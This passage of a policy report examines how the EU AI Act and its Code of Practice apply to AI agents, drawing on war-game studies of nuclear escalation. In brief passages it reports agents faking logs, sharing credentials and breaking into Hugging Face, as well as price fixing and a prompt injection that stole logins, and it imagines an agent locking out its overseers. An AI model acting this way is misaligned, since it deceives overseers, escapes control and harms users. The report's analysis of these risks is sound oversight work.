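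The last objection is that small changes in wording change the results. Touchent ran each condition 30 times. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, the figure rose to 93%. With an otherwise identical English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

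Models can give different answers to identically worded questions. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers) than when they advised the United States (10%), although some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

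All this is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including Payne's 95%, but it does not show that the models can be trusted. A model that gives different advice about nuclear weapons each time someone asks the same question is not a reliable adviser. Consistency is not enough either, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

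### Delegating real decisions

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games are useful as stress tests, which can expose a model's failures, but cannot serve as a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This seems right for all of these experiments, because one game in which a restrained model suddenly uses nuclear weapons shows that its restraint has limits, while a hundred peaceful games would not show that it is safe in a crisis nobody thought to simulate. Matlin also warns that a model acting as referee can cause escalation by how it describes the effects of each move. Rivera and colleagues used a model in that role, so some of the escalation they measured may have come from the referee.

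Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises cover the final decision but not the advice that leads up to it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials may come to rely on an agent's advice so much that they follow it with little thought. The agent would then make the decision in practice, even if a person signs the order. None of these experiments tested how real officials would use a model's advice.

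For less dramatic uses, the experiments give a reason to test agents against each other, with deadlines and opponents that show no restraint, and to prefer limits that do not depend on an agent's judgement of the other side. The two network agents could follow a rule never to send more probes than they receive, but that rule fails if both overcount. A ceiling of 50 probes a minute that the scaffold enforces would take effect at the ninth reply and apply regardless of how the other agent behaved.

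## Whether the AI Act covers agents and whether its system rules fit them

People who argue that agents fall outside explicit regulation usually reason in five steps:

- The AI Act never mentions agents.
- A law does not cover what it does not name.
- The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk systems, and intended purpose largely decides which systems those are.
- A general agent has no particular purpose, so it can escape those duties.
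- Even where the duties apply, lawmakers wrote them for systems that produce outputs, and they do not fit systems that act in chains.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, was early to ask whether agents could escape the AI Act's rules and whether those rules fit them. In an April 2025 talk about its work, Staes-Polet called it "an open question" whether agents would qualify as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues quote the nonprofit's finished report as concluding that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

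### Covered without being named

The Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues call this a deliberate choice, because lawmakers wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need updating whenever the technology changed. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, point out that highly capable agents arrived after the drafting, so legislators could not have considered them. Both accounts can be true, since the drafters did not have refund agents in mind in 2021 but chose wording meant to cover technologies they had not foreseen.

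The AI Act does not name agents, but Nannini and colleagues find that an agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both agents that need approval for each action and agents that never do. The definition allows for adaptiveness after deployment but does not require it, and an agent that keeps notes and adjusts to results is adaptive in this sense. The reference to outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments" fits an agent that moves money better than it fits a chatbot.

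The European Commission also says the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for systems and for general-purpose models apply to them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point, but the critics do not dispute it. Gardhouse and colleagues, for example, think the Act suits agents badly but count most of them as AI systems. The Commission is less sure what should come next. It describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help, including testing agents' safety and security.

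### What makes a system high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes to high-risk status, one through regulated products and one through listed uses. The product route applies only if the product needs an independent safety assessment, and the European Union's amendment of July 2026 narrowed it. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that only automates work inside a machine has no such purpose, but it could still qualify if its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

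Annex III lists the uses, which include recruiting people, under employment, and setting prices for life and health insurance, under essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both routes. They describe the Annex III list as exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it without a new law.

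According to the European Commission, classification under Annex III depends at the outset only on whether a system's intended purpose includes a listed use, and adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose. By the same logic, removing the reviewer does not make an unlisted use high-risk. An agent's autonomy and any risk amplification therefore do not affect how the Act classifies it.

Oddly, this means that a program that can only rank job applicants is high-risk, while a coding agent that can delete a company's live database normally is not. Nannini and colleagues place coding agents under the Act's transparency rules and, if their code ends up in digital products, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on product security. Kiro, the Amazon agent involved in the 13-hour outage, was a coding agent.

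One reasonable defence of the distinction is that a rejected applicant did not choose the program and may never learn why it rejected her, whereas a company that gives a coding agent access to its database can limit that access or keep backups. This defence is weaker when the damage spreads to the company's customers, who did not choose the agent either.

Article 6 also contains an exemption, which the Commission calls a filter. A system with a listed use can avoid the high-risk label if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. The provider decides whether one of these conditions applies, but must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data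 to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

The Commission's draft prevents an agent from passing through this filter in pieces. It treats modules that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, and it explicitly extends this principle to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Suppose a recruitment agent has one module that turns CVs into a standard format, another that finds free slots in managers' calendars and a third that compares candidates. The first two look procedural, but the draft would classify all three together. For classification, the draft therefore looks at the whole chain of actions, which a monitor of single steps fails to do for safety. The draft does this only when the chain as a whole has a listed purpose.

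### Can a general agent stay outside?

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read files, send email and use a browser, and advertises it for any kind of desk work. A customer tells the agent to shortlist candidates for a job. The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, but the company may say it never intended the agent for that purpose.

The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documents. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it was unsettled whether a provider's own description was enough to keep an agent out of the high-risk class, though on a generous reading, one sentence in the terms of service would have been enough.

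The Commission rejects that reading in its draft. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. The office agent is high-risk under this approach.

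The draft in effect reverses the starting point, because it treats a general agent as high-risk until the provider has clearly taken it out of that class. The company could still do this by removing recruitment from its advertising, excluding it in the contract and the manual, and describing the agent's actual uses in detail. Under the draft, these limits should be clear, concrete and consistent across all these materials, but its general principles do not require the provider to block the excluded uses in the software. A customer who uses the agent for recruitment anyway would take on the provider's duties, like the kitchenware shop that repurposed its refund agent to judge creditworthiness.

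It is uncertain how far the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification can be relied on, because they will not be binding even once they are final. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the same dates in *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) and expects the text to shape how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027.

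A provider could also challenge the Commission's reading in court. The draft separates intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, so the provider could object that the Commission is using what was foreseeable to decide what was intended. The Commission would probably answer that the Act ties intention to what the provider publishes, so advertising an agent for any kind of desk work is evidence of a very broad intention. That answer seems convincing for agents sold as able to do anything, but less so for an agent whose provider merely failed to rule out a use in its marketing.

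The case is harder when the agent finds the high-risk use by itself. Suppose the office agent's provider has excluded credit scoring everywhere, and the kitchenware shop asks the agent only to reduce late payments. The agent starts scoring customers on how likely they are to pay and refuses instalments to those with low scores.

Under Article 25, the shop takes over the provider's duties only if it has changed the agent's intended purpose. The article's other two routes, putting one's own name on a system and substantially modifying it, apply only to systems that are already high-risk. An authority could argue that the shop changed the purpose by letting the scoring continue once it knew about it. Until the shop knows, nobody has changed the purpose, even though the agent is already scoring customers. Data-protection law would still apply, but the Act's classification depends on what people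 intend, so unintended escalation does not by itself change an agent's classification.

### Accuracy in a shop with no right answers

Gardhouse and colleagues test the Act against five challenges that agents create: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight. The main rule on performance is Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must also state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions.

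The paper opens with Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in the company's office for a month. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit, but the shop lost money. Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks and adjusted the stock to what employees liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, without noticing that they were taking advantage of it. It once offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told Claude that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

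Anthropic repeated the experiment months later with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

A shop like this is not high-risk, but it shows what an accuracy rule would have to measure. A metal cube has no single correct price. Anthropic could have counted the share of sales made at a sensible price, but an agent that earned €1 on each of 190 sales and lost €25 on each of ten others would be 95% accurate and still lose €60 overall. Profit would be a better measure of the result, but it would say less about how the agent achieved it, since an agent can raise profits by fixing prices, as Claude Fable 5 did in a business simulation.

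The same difficulty affects agents that would be high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Two careful officials could decide the same case differently without either being wrong. The duty to perform consistently does not solve this, because in practice testers measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

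People still judge housing officers by reviewing samples of their decisions and counting how many are overturned on appeal. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the choice of measure open, so a provider could declare similar figures for its system. But providers have no agreed measure, so each can choose one that makes its system look good.

The robustness requirement fits agents better. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems, and Claude's discounts for persistent colleagues were close to such an error. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act's concept of robustness is too narrow, consisting mainly of backups and fail-safe plans. They cite pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which a study found had learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense.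 This did not require any algorithm to break down, and a backup copy would presumably have learned the same thing. However, under the Act providers "may" use such measures to achieve robustness, so they can also use spending limits or tests with other agents.

Article 9 better fits the way agents fail. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep identifying and reducing risks for as long as the system is in use. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that it arguably misses harm from behaviour that nobody foresaw. That is true of some harm, such as a spiral set off by another company's agent, but builders could have prevented or limited much of what has gone wrong with agents. A cap in the refund tool and a sandbox without internet access are both design choices, and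 Article 9 would probably oblige the provider of a high-risk agent to consider them.

### A stop button when nobody can undo the action

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

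A recruitment agent working through 1,000 applications overnight might email 400 rejections before a manager sees in the morning that it has misread a requirement and presses stop. The agent halts at once, as the Act requires, but nobody can unsend the emails, and some candidates may have accepted other jobs by the time the company apologises. For this reason, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stop buttons and rollbacks will work for many agents. An automatic stop needs someone to specify the danger signs in advance, and a rollback needs a known safe state to return to.

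Agents may still be able to meet Article 14. The provider of a hiring agent, for example, could make it hold rejections in a queue for a day before sending them, so that a person who presses stop can still prevent them from going out. Read this way, Article 14 is fairly demanding, because a high-risk agent would have to pause before using any tool whose effects are irreversible. Builders will dislike the delay, and Gardhouse and colleagues are right that oversight can remove much of an agent's commercial appeal. But lawmakers may reasonably decide that speed matters less when the agent is choosing who gets a job.

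The pause helps only if someone uses it, and a manager who has to check 400 rejections in a morning may approve them all. The Act gives companies that use agents (deployers) lighter oversight duties than companies that build them (providers). Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, while deployers must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that deployers have no clear duty to put the specified measures in place.

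That reading may be too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require the employer to approve every rejection, an employer that switches approval off has not followed them. The gap is more serious when the instructions are vague, because deployers often decide which tools and accounts an agent can reach. The party with the most control over the agent's actions then has few specific requirements to follow.

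### Keeping records of a chain

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. For a program that scores loan applications, one line with the input, the score and the time could be enough. For an agent, the record has to contain every tool call and its result, since the agent may reject an application at step 40 because of a note it saved at step 6. This duty suits agents fairly well, because a log is a sequence of events and an agent's chain of actions is easier to reconstruct than the inner workings of its model.

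The main difficulty is whether people can trust the log. During the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents tested ways to run one command while the log showed another. A log that the agent can alter is poor evidence, so the scaffold has to write the log where the agent cannot reach it. Nannini and colleagues apply the same principle to permissions and argue that builders must restrict an agent's access with controls outside the model, not with instructions to the model.

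Even a perfect log of an agent's actions does not necessarily show why the agent took them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations did not always match the reasoning behind their behaviour. A company's log may also end when its agent hands part of the job to another company's agent. Nannini and colleagues list transparency across such shared chains among the problems specific to agents.

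### When behaviour drifts

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The system must be assessed again if it later undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

This works well for a medical device whose maker installs new software on a known date, but an agent's behaviour can change without an update. Suppose a provider assesses its recruitment agent in January. The agent keeps notes on which candidates the managers liked, and by June those notes have led it to reject most people who have taken a career break, even though nobody has changed the model, the scaffold or the instructions.

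Whether the change is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned for. If the provider foresaw that the notes would influence the ranking, tested how much, and set limits, the change may be part of the system it assessed. If it did not foresee this and the agent now discriminates, the change looks like a substantial modification, even though no person modified anything. A provider that cannot tell how the agent's behaviour has changed since January does not know which case applies.

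Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". Because this conclusion concerns untraceable drift, an agent may change in use and still comply if its provider can track the changes and show that they stay within the limits it assessed. For a recruitment agent, the provider could run the same 500 test applications every week and compare the shortlists. That would catch a growing bias against career breaks, but it would miss any change that doesn't affect those shortlists.

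If the AI Act's requirements keep a recruitment agent off the market because its provider cannot say how it has changed, then the Act covers that agent and its rules produce a clear result. Critics sometimes treat this result as proof of a gap in the law, but the weakness is practical. No authority has yet said how much drift the Act allows, so cautious companies may withdraw compliant agents, and careless companies may keep selling agents that break the rules.

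### Misuse, privacy and unequal treatment

On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act gives specific duties to providers of the most capable models but only general cybersecurity duties to providers of agents. The attacks the Act lists include data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act does not list prompt injection, although hidden instructions on a web page have already led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's login details. This is one of the weaker objections, because the list is not exhaustive and a page with hidden instructions can naturally be read as an adversarial example.

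The objection about privacy is stronger. The Act's rules on data quality are written for a provider that has a finite set of data to check before the system goes on sale. A recruitment agent with access to company email keeps finding new data, and may come across a message in which an employee mentions that a friend who has applied for the job is ill. The provider could not have checked that message before launch. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, still restricts what the employer may do with it.

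Equity covers both who benefits from agents and whom they treat unfairly. The Act does little beyond voluntary measures about who benefits. Its main tool against unfair treatment is an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which some deployers must carry out before they start using a high-risk system. This requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer with a recruitment agent does not have to do an assessment. Deployers that do must update it when circumstances change, but they may not recognise gradual drift as a change.

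### The case for a law that does not name agents

None of this shows that the Act should have a separate category for agents. The Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently and for different kinds of products. A company could avoid extra duties for agents by hard-coding a few steps and calling its product a workflow, while lighter duties would give companies a reason to call everything an agent. A job applicant rejected by the software is equally badly off whether the software is an agent or a workflow.

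A general category would also cover agents that hardly need regulating, such as one that sorts holiday photographs. According to Nannini and colleagues, most agents have similar architectures, so a regulator can learn very little from the architecture. They think an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, its external actions and whose rights it affects. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A company that does this will learn more about its agent's risks than one that only checks whether the product meets a definition.

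The Act's history gives some support to both sides. The late addition of rules for general-purpose models suggests that technology-neutral wording sometimes fails. But when lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, agents were already in wide use, and lawmakers still did not create a category for them. They did ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent, and they defined those bans by the harm rather than by the type of technology.

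Defenders of neutral law expect technical standards to provide the detail engineers need, since experts can revise standards more easily than lawmakers can revise a law. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards in preparation partly address agents. The draft on risk management takes a system's autonomy into account, and the one on cybersecurity flags agents that can run arbitrary code.

This argument depends on the standards, and most of them do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Providers of agents therefore lack most of the detail that was supposed to make the neutral law usable.

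The claim that the Act's duties do not fit agents is thus partly right. The duties on accuracy, oversight and record-keeping can apply to chains of actions once someone has worked out how, and Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves mainly ask for standards and guidance. The Act's concepts of intended purpose and substantial modification are harder to fix in that way, because an agent can take up a use that nobody chose and its behaviour can change without anyone modifying it.

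### What applies before December 2027

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. The table lists the new dates alongside the rules that already apply.

| Starting date | Rule | Refund agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people; training staff to understand AI | Yes | Yes |
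| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Yes | Yes, if it communicates with applicants |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses | No | Yes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products | No | No |

The Commission singles out the bans as particularly relevant to agents and says that providers may need to build in safeguards to comply. The bans are also among the few rules for systems that do not depend on intent, because they cover manipulation with a harmful effect as well as manipulation with a harmful aim. If a sales agent discovered that it could sell more by frightening confused elderly customers into spending their savings, its provider could not defend itself by saying that nobody had told the agent to do this. However, the harm has to be significant, which is a high threshold, and a refund agent that pays the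 wrong people falls far below it.

The transparency rules also require providers to mark text, images, audio and video that their systems generate so that a computer can recognise them as artificial. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that this duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December to those already on the market. The duty to train staff became weaker in July. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

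For another year, an agent that screens job applicants will be subject to much the same requirements under the AI Act as one that processes refunds. The GDPR partly fills the gap by limiting fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and the provider of the base model already has its own duties. But the Act does not yet require the builder of the recruitment agent to test its accuracy, keep logs or provide a way to stop it.

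Some agents will have longer to comply, because a provider that lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the Act's cut-off date can keep selling that type without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Replacing an agent's base model would probably count as a significant change, but a year of accumulated notes probably would not. A private employer's recruitment agent could therefore come to behave quite differently from the one first sold and still be exempt.

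## What the rules for base models require about agents

The builder of a recruitment agent has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk requirements, but the company that trained the agent's base model already has duties. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, its provider must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers.

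The European Commission regards these extra duties as partly a response to agents. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it notes that companies use general-purpose models in agents and lists "AI acting outside human control" among the risks the duties address.

### How a model enters the class

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is 100 times the threshold the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) reports that about 25 models had passed the higher threshold by 2025.

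The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 52* of the same text lets the provider argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment of all the criteria, and the Commission adds that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". Autonomy can therefore change a model's legal class, although it doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. Carey objects that nobody has explained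 how to weigh the criteria against each other, which makes designation hard to predict.

The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold counts only the computing used in training. Adding a scaffold and a payment tool to a model, or letting the agent work for 34 hours, takes no training. Carey points out that developers can also make a model more capable without exceeding the threshold by shifting computing from training to when the model is running.

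Building an agent on somebody else's model does not normally make a company a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that even companies that retrain a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. PPC Land reports that, as a guide, the retraining must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that threshold is 10<sup>25</sup>. A company that uses 10<sup>21</sup> operations to adapt the model to handle refunds reaches 0.01% of the threshold.

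### What Article 55 adds

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, gives these providers four extra duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

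The article does not mention agents or tools, but the word "use" is broad enough to cover what a model does inside an agent. The details are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the chapter with comments from companies and civil society. It applies to model providers, not system providers, but it expects model providers to consider, "as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture" around the model and the computing power available when it runs.

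### The Code applied to one model

Suppose the company that made the refund agent's base model has trained a successor with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The company has signed the Code and plans to advertise the new model for use in agents.

Its first task is to identify the systemic risks. It must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
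- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The company must also search for other systemic risks, such as risks to privacy or economic security. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, lists possible sources of risk in its appendices to help with this search. Many of the entries describe agents, though they rarely use the word.

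| Source of risk | Wording in the Code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "capabilities to operate autonomously" | An agent processes refunds all night without asking anyone |
| What the model can do | "capabilities to use tools, including 'computer use'" | An agent operates a web browser |
| What the model tends to do | "'colluding' with other AI models/systems" | OpenAI's agents shared login details on their message board |
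| What the model tends to do | "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems" | Two network agents probe each other faster and faster |
| The model's circumstances | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" | A shop connects an agent to its payment account |
| The model's circumstances | "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" | A manager stops approving an agent's actions |

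The Code also treats a risk as more serious if it can develop faster than people can respond, set off other risks or cause damage that is hard to reverse. Chains of actions are dangerous for much the same reasons.

The company then tests the model. The tests must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)", so a question-and-answer test would not be enough for a model meant for agents. If the company knows that customers connect its current model to email and payment accounts, it should test the new one with similar tools, unless it can rule out a similar use. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most such tests. Outside experts must usually run tests too, but the company can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

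This is a strength of the Code, since models that refuse a harmful request in a chat may carry it out once they have tools. Testers may also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards to see everything it can do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of that kind, so a company running such tests needs a well-sealed sandbox.

Next, the company works out how each risk could lead to harm. For loss of control, it might imagine an agent that maintains software for a water utility. The agent loses its access halfway through a repair, restores it with an engineer's saved password and locks out the staff who try to stop it. The company must estimate how likely and how severe this outcome is. It may express the result as a probability, a sum of money or a word such as "moderate", so two companies could both call this scenario moderate and mean very different things.

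The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, using risk levels it defined in advance. For cyberattacks, a model might reach one level if it can break into a small company's network without help, and the next if it can do the same to a bank. The company must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or somebody disables a safeguard. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment.

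The Code requires companies to base these levels on what a model can do, but lets them choose whether to include what it tends to do. This is a weakness when the rules are applied to agents, because two models that can carry out the same attack may differ greatly in how readily they start one, as Anthropic's models did in its simulated hacking tests.

The Code gives eight examples of safeguards, such as filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse some requests, and giving access only to approved customers at first. One example, "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", is written for agents and covers measures such as identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. With an identifier, a bank could see that a payment request came from an agent. The Code offers these techniques only as an example, although Nugteren describes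 them as a requirement in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. A company can choose other safeguards if they are appropriate and hold up against people who try to defeat them.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must state the company's assumptions about how others will build the model into systems. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant test. For an agent, each sample can be the record of a whole run.

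After release, the company must monitor the model inside any agents it sells. For agents that others build, the Code suggests collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and searching public forums. The company must also run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, which could include the day it gives the model a new tool.

### Tools and settings that nobody foresaw

Even a company that follows all these steps cannot test every agent. The public tools that Stein collected form about 15.7 billion pairs, and an agent may use dozens of tools in an order it chooses. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model providers cannot fully manage an agent's risks, and that somebody has to continue the work where the agent is in use.

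The company could learn something useful without testing every pair. Tests on a few common types of tool, such as email, payments and code, would probably show whether the model looks for a way around a blocked payment, but they would not reveal that one shop's list of "all contacts" includes journalists.

Often only the model's provider has to look for this problem. Carey describes a blind spot between the Act's rules for models and its rules for systems. Someone who builds an agent on a model with systemic risk has only light duties, mostly about transparency, unless the agent is high-risk. The provider must therefore consider tools it will never see, and the builder who chooses those tools may have no duty to assess what they could do. The Code encourages providers and builders to share information, but it binds only companies that have signed it, and a builder of refund agents has no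 reason to sign.

### Agents on smaller models

The extra duties also do not apply to an agent whose base model is below the threshold, unless the Commission designates the model. Carey argues that such a model could still pose a systemic risk if a company built it into critical infrastructure, while a much larger model might pose none. For example, an agent that runs a power station's controls can do great damage even if its model has limited general abilities.

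Designation is meant for such cases, and its criteria fit agents fairly well. But the Commission first has to notice the model, and the tools may belong to one customer's scaffold. It would be odd to designate a modest model, and burden its provider in every market, because a single power company had connected it to a turbine. Stricter rules for the power company's system would be a more natural remedy, and AI used as a safety component in electricity supply is among the high-risk uses.

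The threshold may soon also catch too many models. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They expect hundreds of models to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years and want the Commission to raise the threshold or add other criteria. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. If it raises the threshold to keep the class small, more agents will run on models outside that class, and designation will matter more.

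### A voluntary code for a binding duty

Article 55 is binding, which weakens critics' common objection that the Code is voluntary. PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

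A company that doesn't sign the Code mainly loses a ready-made method, while the public loses the Code's more detailed requirements. Article 55 does not specify that tests must include a scaffold or that a provider must consider collusion between agents. A provider outside the Code could argue that its tests are adequate without these steps, although the article's demand for state-of-the-art testing would make that hard to defend for a model sold to run agents. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

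A more serious concern is how much the Code lets its signatories decide. Carey, writing about its drafts, warned that companies would define the risks they themselves create and would favour risks they can measure. The final text still lets each company set its own levels of acceptable risk. The company must justify those levels in writing, and the AI Office can challenge a poor justification, but the Code sets no common risk limit for all agent-capable models.

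### Harm that is too small or too ordinary

Most of a refund agent's mistakes would never count as systemic, because the definition requires a significant impact on the EU market. A shop's loss of €90,000 to wrong refunds is far too small to meet that requirement.

Now suppose that 1,000 shops use agents built on the same model, and a shared flaw makes the agents misread refund policies, costing each shop €90,000 on the same day. The total is €90 million, and the loss has spread through products built on one model. It may still not count as a systemic risk, because such a risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker models misread refund policies too.

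Lawmakers had a reason to limit Article 55 to large harms. No provider could prevent every error that any customer's agent might make, and the shops can sue or change supplier. Some safeguards against large harms will also prevent small ones. A model that has learned to stop when its task is broken is less likely to attack another company or remove a shop's refund limit. But Article 55 does not require the provider to check whether the smaller harm has become rarer.

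### Who answers when agents interact?

The Code's references to collusion and conflict concern the tendencies of a single model. Nugteren objects that tests of one model cannot detect behaviour that exists only when models interact. In an experiment that Nugteren cites, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with less than 3% when each worked alone. This shows that models which test well separately can still be harmful in combination. But the experiment was about people who deliberately combine safe models to do harm, so it does not show that agents cause such harm without anyone intending it.

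The two network agents from the earlier example have the same problem, because an agent that does not escalate with one partner may escalate with another. A provider could catch some of this escalation by testing its model against copies of itself and against more aggressive partners, and the Code's wording on conflict is a good reason to do so. But no provider can test against every agent its model will meet, partly because some of them do not exist yet.

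If two such agents send so many probes that they bring down a hospital's network, it is unclear who should have prevented it. Both model providers may have tested carefully, both builders may have followed the instructions, and each owner saw only half of the exchange. Nugteren notes that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse how their systems interact with others, but each provider does so alone, and the Act has no mechanism for combining their findings. Providers of agents outside the high-risk class do not have even this duty.

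### Do the model rules close the gap?

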